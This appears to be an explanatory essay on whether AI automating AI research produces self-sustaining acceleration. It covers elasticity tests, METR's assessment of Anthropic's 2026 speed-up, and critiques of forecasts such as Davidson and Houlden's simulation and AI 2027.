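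A bigger problem is that the fourfold gain is in people's own work, and people are only one input to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' salaries. If labor has a weight of one third, making it four times as productive raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3 percent per ECI point, which is below even the threshold of 7 percent.

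Another way to estimate ε(R,C), without self-reports, is to multiply γ (the value of extra capability relative to extra copies of an AI researcher) by the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers. Estimates of γ are between 0.15 and 0.3, so a laboratory would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on that share, but they quote OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The coding share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, but it could have ended at 5 percent or at 60.

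All of these calculations use an average over the 16 points, but the test depends on the current value. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain rose in a straight line from zero, an average of 9 percent would mean about 17 percent at the end, which is above the threshold.

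The ratio used for r is also valid only under steady growth (balanced growth, in economists' terms), which recursive self-improvement would end. The test is therefore most reliable before the acceleration that forecasters want to detect. It also measures only the loop's current strength, so a product above 1 would not show that progress will keep speeding up.

The product was probably below 1 for most of 2025 and early 2026. The main reason to think so is that the 9 percent is more likely to be too high than too low. The margin is too small to say much about the end of 2026.

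### Acceleration that stays narrow or soon stalls

Even a product above 1 could make little difference outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into research. Whether the broad ones also speed up depends on what fraction of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and on whether that fraction shrinks as efficiency rises.

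Suppose the growth rate of efficiency, A, rises in proportion to A^0.2, while the fraction of that growth that carries over to broad capabilities falls in proportion to A^−0.3. The growth rate of broad capabilities then falls in proportion to A^−0.1. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, it is growing four times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing half as fast.

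This could happen if AI systems became superhuman at optimizing algorithms while data for other kinds of work stayed scarce. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimization problems. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it in areas where a machine can check the answers, such as software, games and mathematics. They add that it might not stay narrow, because a system optimizing only for benchmark scores could happen to find a way of learning from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

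Progress might also speed up and then stall, a pattern called a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. Making the second process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, and making it a thousand times as efficient cuts the total to 50.05. However fast the second process improves, overall efficiency can never more than double. At the start, a 1 percent gain in the second process raises overall efficiency by half a percent, but after the tenfold improvement the same gain adds less than a tenth of a percent.

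A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to the best possible performance. If the code that runs a model's calculations uses half of the chips' capacity, it can improve at most twofold. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve.

Applying the test during a spurt could give a product above 1 and a badly wrong forecast. To guard against this, Cunningham and colleagues propose recording which kinds of algorithm AI helps with most. They expect larger gains where checking a result takes few resources, such as making a model cheaper to run, than where it takes many, such as designing a new architecture. If most of a laboratory's gains are of the first kind, a stall is more likely.

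### Loops through other industries and through money

The test leaves out two kinds of feedback that could make up for a weak loop inside the laboratory. Better AI can speed up research in other fields, including the design of the chips it runs on, and it can earn money for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a model with several research sectors.

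With several sectors, the model needs a table of elasticities instead of a single product, to record how much an advance in each sector speeds up progress in every other. Suppose that 1 percent better software raises the yearly amount of software progress by 0.7 percent and of chip progress by 0.4 percent, and that 1 percent better chips raises chip progress by 0.7 percent and software progress by 0.4 percent. Each sector on its own slows down, because 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1 percent, so both speed up.

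The 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the table. It is the strength of the feedback once gains have spread through all sectors and settled into stable proportions. Growth becomes super-exponential if this eigenvalue is above 1. The single-loop test is the special case of a table with one entry.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. The six-year estimate deserves no more trust than other growth models' estimates of the time to a singularity, which can quadruple when one parameter changes slightly. The 5 percent figure is more interesting because it suggests that a little automation in other sectors has a large effect.

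Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the probability that each loop could sustain acceleration alone at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production, which is the slowest of the three. These estimates are judgments that accompany the mathematical work, not results of it.

The money loop also works within a single company. The research loop has a strength of 0.56, so the money loop would have to supply the other 0.44 for the feedback to sustain itself. If two thirds of the research budget goes on computing power, and spending on training and research rises in line with the company's income, each ECI point would have to raise that income by about 4 percent. This rough calculation is not in the paper, though all its inputs are.

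AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled every year. If efficiency also triples and the computing power used for training grows about 4.5-fold, the index should rise by about 17 points a year, so revenue grows between 6 and 7 percent per point. The combined loop therefore passes the test if we assume that all the new revenue came from better models. That assumption is too strong, because some of the revenue surely came from customers who were slow to discover existing models. Cunningham and colleagues also note that laboratories get most of their money from investors rather than customers. Chip prices would also rise substantially if the whole industry bought more, though one company's purchases have little effect on them.

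### A reproduction number for AI research

Epidemiologists judge whether an outbreak will grow by its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) defines a similar number for AI research. It is the gain in research productivity from a more capable AI, times the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development if this number is above 1, but its effect fades if the number is below 1.

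In the Jones equation, the reproduction number equals the product in the three-factor test, so the agreement between the two papers isn't evidence that either is right about AI. Burtsev adds a delay between an improvement and its effect on research. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and the delay is six months, the extra progress from an improvement can double no faster than about every ten months, however many researchers a laboratory has. More staff or chips make progress faster, but in his basic model they don't change the reproduction number.

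The speed of progress is therefore not evidence of whether the feedback sustains itself. Burtsev illustrates this with invented scenarios. Without feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach human-level ability and 96 to reach superintelligence. Feedback with a reproduction number that never reaches 1 shortens these times to 21 and 74 years. In the scenario with the strongest feedback, AI reaches both levels within five years, less than six months apart. These times are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and Burtsev chose it by hand.

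The reproduction number can also be above 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every laboratory in it. For example, if three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.6 and gain another 0.25 from each of the other two, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs, the total is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, laboratories that share a lot get from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, while secretive ones take 6.1 years, even though the laboratories that share put in 20 percent less effort.

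This seriously complicates any attempt to settle the question at one company, because Anthropic could fail the test while the industry passed it. But if Anthropic passed, the industry would pass too, because in this model the industry's number is never below that of any single company.

### What happened at Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic has its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), progress has to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation has to be a plausible cause. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached this threshold, and invited METR to check.

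The check weakened that claim considerably. METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, which began in March 2024 according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Indian Express gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that ratio. After considering other evidence, METR estimated a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3.

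Cotra reports that by early November Anthropic was telling prospective investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thinks the company already has. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version. Her reading is reasonable, but much of METR's range is below 2, and METR compared the new pace with an average, not with the fastest earlier rate.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR estimated AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused it. 80,000 Hours adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. Ruling out other causes matters because progress on public benchmarks had sped up once before, when companies introduced reasoning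 models.

None of this shows that the feedback sustains itself. Anthropic's staff and chips were still growing, and a loop with a product below 1 can multiply the effect of that growth. If the product is p and outside inputs keep growing at their usual rate, progress eventually settles at 1 ÷ (1 − p) times its pace without feedback. September's p of 0.56 gives 2.3 times that pace. A pace of 1.9 times needs a p of only 0.47, or about 0.42 if AI caused 80 percent of the speed-up.

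So the doubling is roughly what the September calculation implies. After that, the pace levels off if the product is below 1 and inputs are steady, but keeps rising if the product is above 1. Anthropic's scores seem to follow a line that became about twice as steep in October 2025, which looks more like a one-time step in pace than a continuing rise. But one year is too short to tell, and METR thought AI's contribution had grown over time. It also found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

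Cotra argues that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. Algorithms are only one source of capability, so if computing power grows as before, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast. Labor is only one input to better algorithms, and if experiments matter equally, labor has to rise by the square of that speed-up. After allowing for problems getting harder, she estimates that productivity has to rise about tenfold, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported.

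The match is less impressive than it looks, because almost any figure the staff might have given would have matched some part of METR's range. If we use the growth rates of Cunningham and colleagues and leave out the harder problems, a speed-up of 1.9 does require about 10 times the labor. But a speed-up of 1.3 requires only 3 times as much, and a speed-up of 3 requires 33 times.

The twelvefold figure can also update the September test. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half as much. For that doubling to reach the threshold of 15 percent per ECI point, the newer models would have to score no more than about 4.5 points above Mythos 5, which is about seven weeks of progress at 1.9 times the usual 17 points a year. The reports were a few months apart, which suggests a larger gap, so even these very generous self-reports probably fall somewhat short of the threshold.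 If labor counts for only a third of research effort, they fall far short.

Other signs of AI's usefulness are harder to convert into research effort. Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Anthropic also reports, in a comparison that Cunningham and colleagues cite, that Mythos Preview made better decisions about AI research than people did 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. The acceleration might also be narrow, since METR's finding applies to the kinds of tasks that are easy to measure, as 80,000 Hours notes.

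Outsiders can test the public models and calculate their ECI scores, but they can't do this for the three unreleased models METR included, which finished training between July and October. They also can't check the productivity reports, OpenAI's 100-fold figure, or most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent, which Anthropic redacted. Even the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, because METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers on both sides were very unsure how to put it together.

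Cunningham and colleagues ask companies for three figures in particular: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the laboratory, how the research budget is divided among people, data, experiments and AI researchers, and what share of technical advances AI produces. With the first two, forecasters could measure r instead of assuming it is 1, and might learn which row of the table is closest to the truth. The ideal way to estimate ε(R,C) would be a randomized trial that gives some researchers a more capable model than others and measures how much more they get done.

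## Forecasts of the period after automation, and how they have fared

Two groups have already built complete models of what happens once AI systems do all AI research, and assigned probabilities to the results. Much of the evidence they needed did not exist, so they guessed. Both groups published their guesses, so outsiders can check how much each forecast depends on them.

### A simulation of the first year

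Davidson and Houlden's August 2025 simulation for Forethought begins when a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This immediately raises research labor 900-fold. After that, the company gets no more chips and never pauses its work for safety or legal checks.

Each run draws four numbers at random from these ranges:

| Input | Lowest | Median | Highest |
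|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of AI progress at the recent pace | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Number of times the pace doubles when the number of researchers doubles, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The distance is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range. For the other inputs, every doubling within the range is equally likely, so a speed-up between 2 and 4 is as likely as one between 16 and 32. The value of r already allows for scarce experiments, assuming that the elasticity of substitution between labor and computing power is exactly 1. That assumption is one of the points in dispute over bottlenecks.

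The simulation then works through one doubling of software at a time. Davidson and Houlden count any improvement as a doubling if it is as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. By that measure they estimate that software has recently doubled every three months, so an initial speed-up of 8 cuts the first doubling to 11 days. Every later doubling takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. At the median values this is 0.97, so each doubling is about 3 percent shorter than the last. But r also falls a little after every doubling, so the doublings eventually get longer again.

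| AI progress, measured in years at the recent pace | Chance of fitting into one year | Chance of fitting into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden round the one-year figures to 60 and 20 percent and warn readers not to trust more than the first digit. Broadly, they conclude that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as it has been, and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be thirty times as fast without a radically new approach to AI. Three years of progress at the past rate is roughly the gap between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT, or between ChatGPT and o3, OpenAI's reasoning model of 2025.

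### Where the inputs came from

Davidson and Houlden used a survey of five AI researchers to estimate the initial speed-up. The researchers' direct estimates of how much faster AI progress would be ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Davidson and Houlden convert this to a tenfold speed-up in software, because they attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to computing power. When the same researchers considered each source of speed-up separately, their answers implied a 28-fold speed-up. A simple growth formula gives a 15-fold speed-up, because thirty times as many researchers raise the pace 2.8-fold and thirty times the thinking speed raises it another 5.5-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median of 8, below most of these figures, because weaker AI systems would probably have made the easiest improvements already.

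Their r started at 1.4, an estimate for computer vision. Five adjustments took it up to 4 and back down to 1.2.

Davidson and Houlden's estimate of how far software can improve before reaching its limits is even more speculative. They assume that the first AI able to replace all the researchers needs about 10,000 times as much computation to train as a person uses in a lifetime of learning. They then list seven ways in which a machine could learn more efficiently than a person. For example, a brain takes in very little data for its size, and a machine without that limitation might learn 10 to 100,000 times as efficiently. Better data might bring a 3-fold to 300-fold gain, and a fundamentally better learning algorithm 3-fold to 30-fold. The seven gains multiply to between 10^4 and 10^14, but they cut the upper figure to 10^10, partly because some of the gains may overlap.

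### Which guess matters most

A short calculation nearly reproduces the one-year results without the simulation. It assumes that r is exactly 1 and software has no limits, so the initial speed-up lasts all year. Since software accounts for half of ordinary progress, fitting three years of AI progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. The chance of drawing a speed-up of 6 or more from the assumed range is 60 percent. Ten years of progress requires a speed-up of 20, and the chance of drawing at least that is 17 percent.

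These figures almost match the simulation's 57 and 18 percent. Over a whole year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that fade seem to cancel out, so the result depends mainly on the guess about the starting speed. Feedback matters much more over four months. The simulation gives a 41 percent chance of three years' progress in that time and a 12 percent chance of ten, whereas a constant speed would give 21 percent and zero.

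The distance to the limits mainly affects the chance of the most dramatic outcomes. After a reader noticed that Davidson and Houlden had added up the seven possible gains incorrectly, Davidson reran the simulation with the upper figure raised from 10^10 to 10^16. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one hardly changed, but the chance of fitting ten years into one rose from about 15% to about 25%.

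A more realistic version of the simulation, in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation, also raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year, from 17 to 32 percent. Davidson and Houlden gave this version a higher r and more distant limits because it starts earlier. Those changes outweighed the effect of early automation, which should lower the chance by using up some of the easy improvements.

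### Precise arithmetic on rough guesses

Another reader objected that the paper was far more elaborate than its evidence justified. The reader found no argument in it for why a better learning algorithm should bring a gain of 3-fold to 30-fold, rather than 300-fold or three million-fold, and thought the laws of physics hardly narrowed the range. The reader added that people who skimmed forty pages of equations and simulations might conclude that years of research had established the answer.

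Davidson answered that the model was only four lines of code, and that the paper was long because it approached each input from several directions. He agreed that the reader had picked the weakest number and that a much wider range would be fair. He added caveats and removed the word "exactly" from a sentence promising to evaluate how dramatic the explosion would be. But he defended the simulation, saying that it showed what his assumptions implied and let other people substitute their own.

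The reader was right about the evidence, and running a guess through a simulation thousands of times does not improve it. Publishing the ranges was still worthwhile. If Davidson and Houlden had published only the 60 percent chance, nobody could have worked out that this figure was mostly a guess about how fast progress would be initially.

### A curve that reaches infinity from almost anywhere

The second group, the AI Futures Project, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In it, AI systems nearly automate all coding in early 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

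In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast, with 30 copies for every human engineer. The first of their two models extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80 percent success, which was then 15 minutes and, by their estimate, doubling every four and a half months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on METR's tasks, while Jurkovic thought six weeks would be enough. The second model estimates when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then adds time for abilities the benchmark doesn't cover, such as working in very large codebases.

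The models gave medians of 2027 and 2028. After allowing for everything else they could think of, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Jurkovic gave 2028.

Both gave substantial weight, 45 and 40 percent, to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. The critic titotal, a computational physicist, showed how little this curve depends on the data. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, then n doublings take

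45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

and this total stays below 45 months however large n is. The horizon therefore becomes infinite around the end of 2028, wherever it starts.

The horizon has to grow a thousandfold to get from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's six weeks of working time, which takes 29 months on this curve. If AI in early 2025 could only manage tasks that took a person 15 nanoseconds, its horizon would be 60 billion times shorter and would have to grow 60 trillion-fold. That would take 45 months, only 16 months longer.

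The full model was less extreme because it also gave weight to curves without this property. When someone ran the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

In the same critique, titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 one was infinite and the other had reached only a few months. According to the critique, running the model backwards implied that progress was 66 percent faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had put the effect of AI tools at 3 to 30 percent. titotal also pointed out that the write-up presented a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves.

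### What the forecasters conceded

The forecasters paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts a few of the criticisms and rejects most. Titotal had argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on such a weak model and would do better to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better.

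An update dated May 2025, which became public while titotal was finishing the critique, replaced the fixed 10 percent with a range of values. It changed Lifland's median to 2029 in one model and 2030 in the other. In their first reply to titotal, the forecasters doubted that the criticisms would change their dates much, but they later amended this to say that the criticisms might.

The forecasters later found an error of their own, which had brought the median forward by about nine months. The model assumes that AI speeds up research more and more on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, AI should have made progress 1.87 times as fast at the halfway point, but the code made it 3.06 times as fast.

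In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland still defends the claim that AI's horizon will become infinite. He argues that AI will eventually beat the best people at tasks of any length, so there will be no length at which it fails most of the time. For the horizon to become infinite, the curve has to steepen at some point, and he now gives about 90 percent weight to accelerating curves.

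At most, this argument shows that the horizon eventually becomes infinite. The date depends on how quickly the doublings shorten, which Lifland says is very hard to determine. He relies mainly on an intuition that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks. That may well be true, but it is hard to turn into a percentage. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last, instead of 10 percent less, the original curve would reach infinity in 2032. At 2 percent, it would get there around the end of 2043.

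### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced the earlier models at the end of December 2025. It models events in three stages, through full automation and beyond.

The first ends with an automated coder, which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The model still extends METR's trend, but it plots progress against effective computing power (training computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) instead of calendar time. The trend therefore slows if companies run short of chips or recruits, and speeds up if AI makes research faster.

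In the second stage, AI acquires what the forecasters call research taste, or skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The stage ends when AI matches the taste of the company's best researcher. At that point human researchers are obsolete, so research is fully automated.

The last stage ends at superintelligence. A superintelligent AI must be twice as far ahead of the best people as they are of the median professional, at practically every mental task.

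Research taste matters so much because experiments are the bottleneck once AI has automated coding, so further speedups in coding help less and less. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable without using more chips. The AI Futures Project therefore expects taste to drive an intelligence explosion, if there is one.

The model tests whether taste could do this alone by calculating how long AI takes to double the speed-up it gives to research, and whether the next doubling takes less time. The result depends on how much more valuable the best researcher's experiments are than the median researcher's, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find. The balance between these factors is much like the one between λ and β. With median inputs, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, so taste alone doesn't produce a runaway, but it does in 38 percent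 of the simulations. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the one before. Doubling times shrink at least that much in only 17 percent of the new simulations.

In the model, superintelligence can still arrive without runaway improvement in AI's research taste, because the company's computing power can keep growing. This is an advantage over Davidson and Houlden's simulation. A weakness is that nobody has measured how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters inferred the rate from how fast AI had passed through the range of human ability on other measures, and research taste may not follow the same pattern.

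Lifland and *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, each ran the model with their own inputs and then adjusted the results for what they thought the model left out.

| Forecast, December 2025 | From the model | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland: automated coder, median | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland: superintelligence within 1 year of the automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland: superintelligence within 3 years of the automated coder | 43% | 60% |
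| Kokotajlo: automated coder, median | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo: AI matching the best human researcher, median | 2030 | 2031 |

Lifland made the largest adjustment to a probability, raising it from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip design, chip production and the rest of the economy. These could matter a great deal over three years, but the extra 17 points are his own judgment.

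### Later, then earlier

Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began writing *AI 2027*. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* that Kokotajlo had moved it to 2028 by the time titotal's critique appeared in June 2025.

The December model made a much bigger change. With median inputs, it put the superhuman coder at the end of 2031, three to five years later than the original model did, depending on which of the original curves is used for comparison. The AI Futures Project attributes more of this shift to improvements in the model than to new evidence about AI.

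It divides the five-year difference into four parts. About one year came from new estimates of the inputs, mostly for the time horizon. Another came from expecting slower growth in companies' computing power and staff. A third came from including the computing power that experiments need, which the old model left out.

The remaining two years came from a lower estimate of how much AI's help with research speeds up progress before the superhuman coder arrives. The bug explains part of this change. The old model also assumed, without the forecasters realizing it, that if AI permanently doubled the speed of research, software would permanently improve twice as fast. In the Jones equation this is true only if β is zero, which means that ideas never get harder to find.

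Lifland's own forecast moved much less than the model did, from 2030 to 2032, for a slightly different milestone. He had suspected that the first model contained mistakes he didn't know about and had added time for them. By the standard of the later model, his forecast was better than the first model's. Even the end of 2031 was well inside the first model's 80 percent range, 2025 to 2039. The year in the scenario's title doesn't show how uncertain he was.

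The forecasters moved their dates earlier again in April and August 2026. Kokotajlo had explained in December what would make him do this. He thought progress on benchmarks would more likely than not slow within a year or two, and said he would expect automation sooner if progress didn't slow or if AI companies' revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. Writing such conditions down in advance makes a revision easier to judge, because the forecaster can't choose a convenient explanation afterwards.

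Up to late 2026, AI appears to have sped up AI progress at least as much as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. The scenario had AI making software progress 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 as people could alone. If software accounts for half of all progress, overall progress would be about 1.25 times as fast. METR estimated a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times at Anthropic over the year from October 2025. The comparison is loose because METR's baseline was an earlier period in which AI already helped a little. The scenario will be harder to match in early 2027, when it has AI close to automating all coding.

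### What has come due so far

No forecast of the period after full automation can be tested yet, because no company has fully automated its research. So far events have tested only forecasts of the approach to automation. Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent estimate can't be tested until a company replaces all of its researchers, and the AI Futures Project's probabilities for superintelligence can't be tested until an automated coder exists.

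Forecasters disagree widely even about the period before automation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports forecasts of when AI will succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take human experts eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Lifland and Jurkovic's accelerating curve reaches eight hours in the autumn of 2026, and their ordinary exponential does so in early 2027, before any allowance for AI speeding up research.

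METR may struggle to determine which forecasters were right, because an AI with an 80 percent time horizon of eight hours would probably have a 50 percent time horizon well above 16 hours, where METR's measurements become unreliable.

Other surveys cover shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes one that covered a single year. About half of the questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest were about real-world effects such as cyberattacks and revenue. A forecaster can do well on such questions without knowing anything about r, because people were still doing most of the research that year.

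*Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a survey METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closest to covering the period after automation. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated how likely automated research was to cause a rapid acceleration. The experts gave a 20 percent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the superforecasters gave 8 percent.

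These numbers are much lower than Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent, but both groups' forecasts are compatible with it. Davidson and Houlden's simulation assumes full automation, whereas the survey's respondents also had to judge whether the acceleration would come in time. If only full automation could make progress three times as fast, and would do so 60 percent of the time, then the experts' answer implies a one-in-three chance of full automation early enough, and the superforecasters' answer implies about 13 percent.

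However, the acceleration forecast in the survey might not require full automation. The top of METR's range for Anthropic was already 3 while people still directed the work, so even this forecast could come true without testing anyone's view of what follows full automation.

It also won't do much to show which group forecasts better. The experts gave the acceleration a 20 percent chance and the superforecasters gave it 8 percent, so if it doesn't happen, the superforecasters will have been only slightly more accurate. The acceleration would favor the experts more strongly, but with eight people in one group and ten in the other, neither result would justify much confidence in the more accurate group's other forecasts.

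Progress before automation could still provide indirect evidence about what comes after. Lifland argues that if AI automates coding soon, it will have needed relatively little extra computing power and algorithmic progress, so superintelligence probably won't need much more either. In his model, which includes this connection, 35 percent of the simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027 have stronger feedback from research taste than the original *AI 2027* model, about twice the share among all simulations.

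Kokotajlo isn't sure that later automation would mean slower progress afterwards. If automation takes longer, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, which could make progress extremely fast. He also trusts the model less for what follows automation than for when automation comes. In December 2025 he expected little evidence about the period after automation to emerge over the following year, and thought that disagreements about how to model that period mattered more than the values of the inputs.
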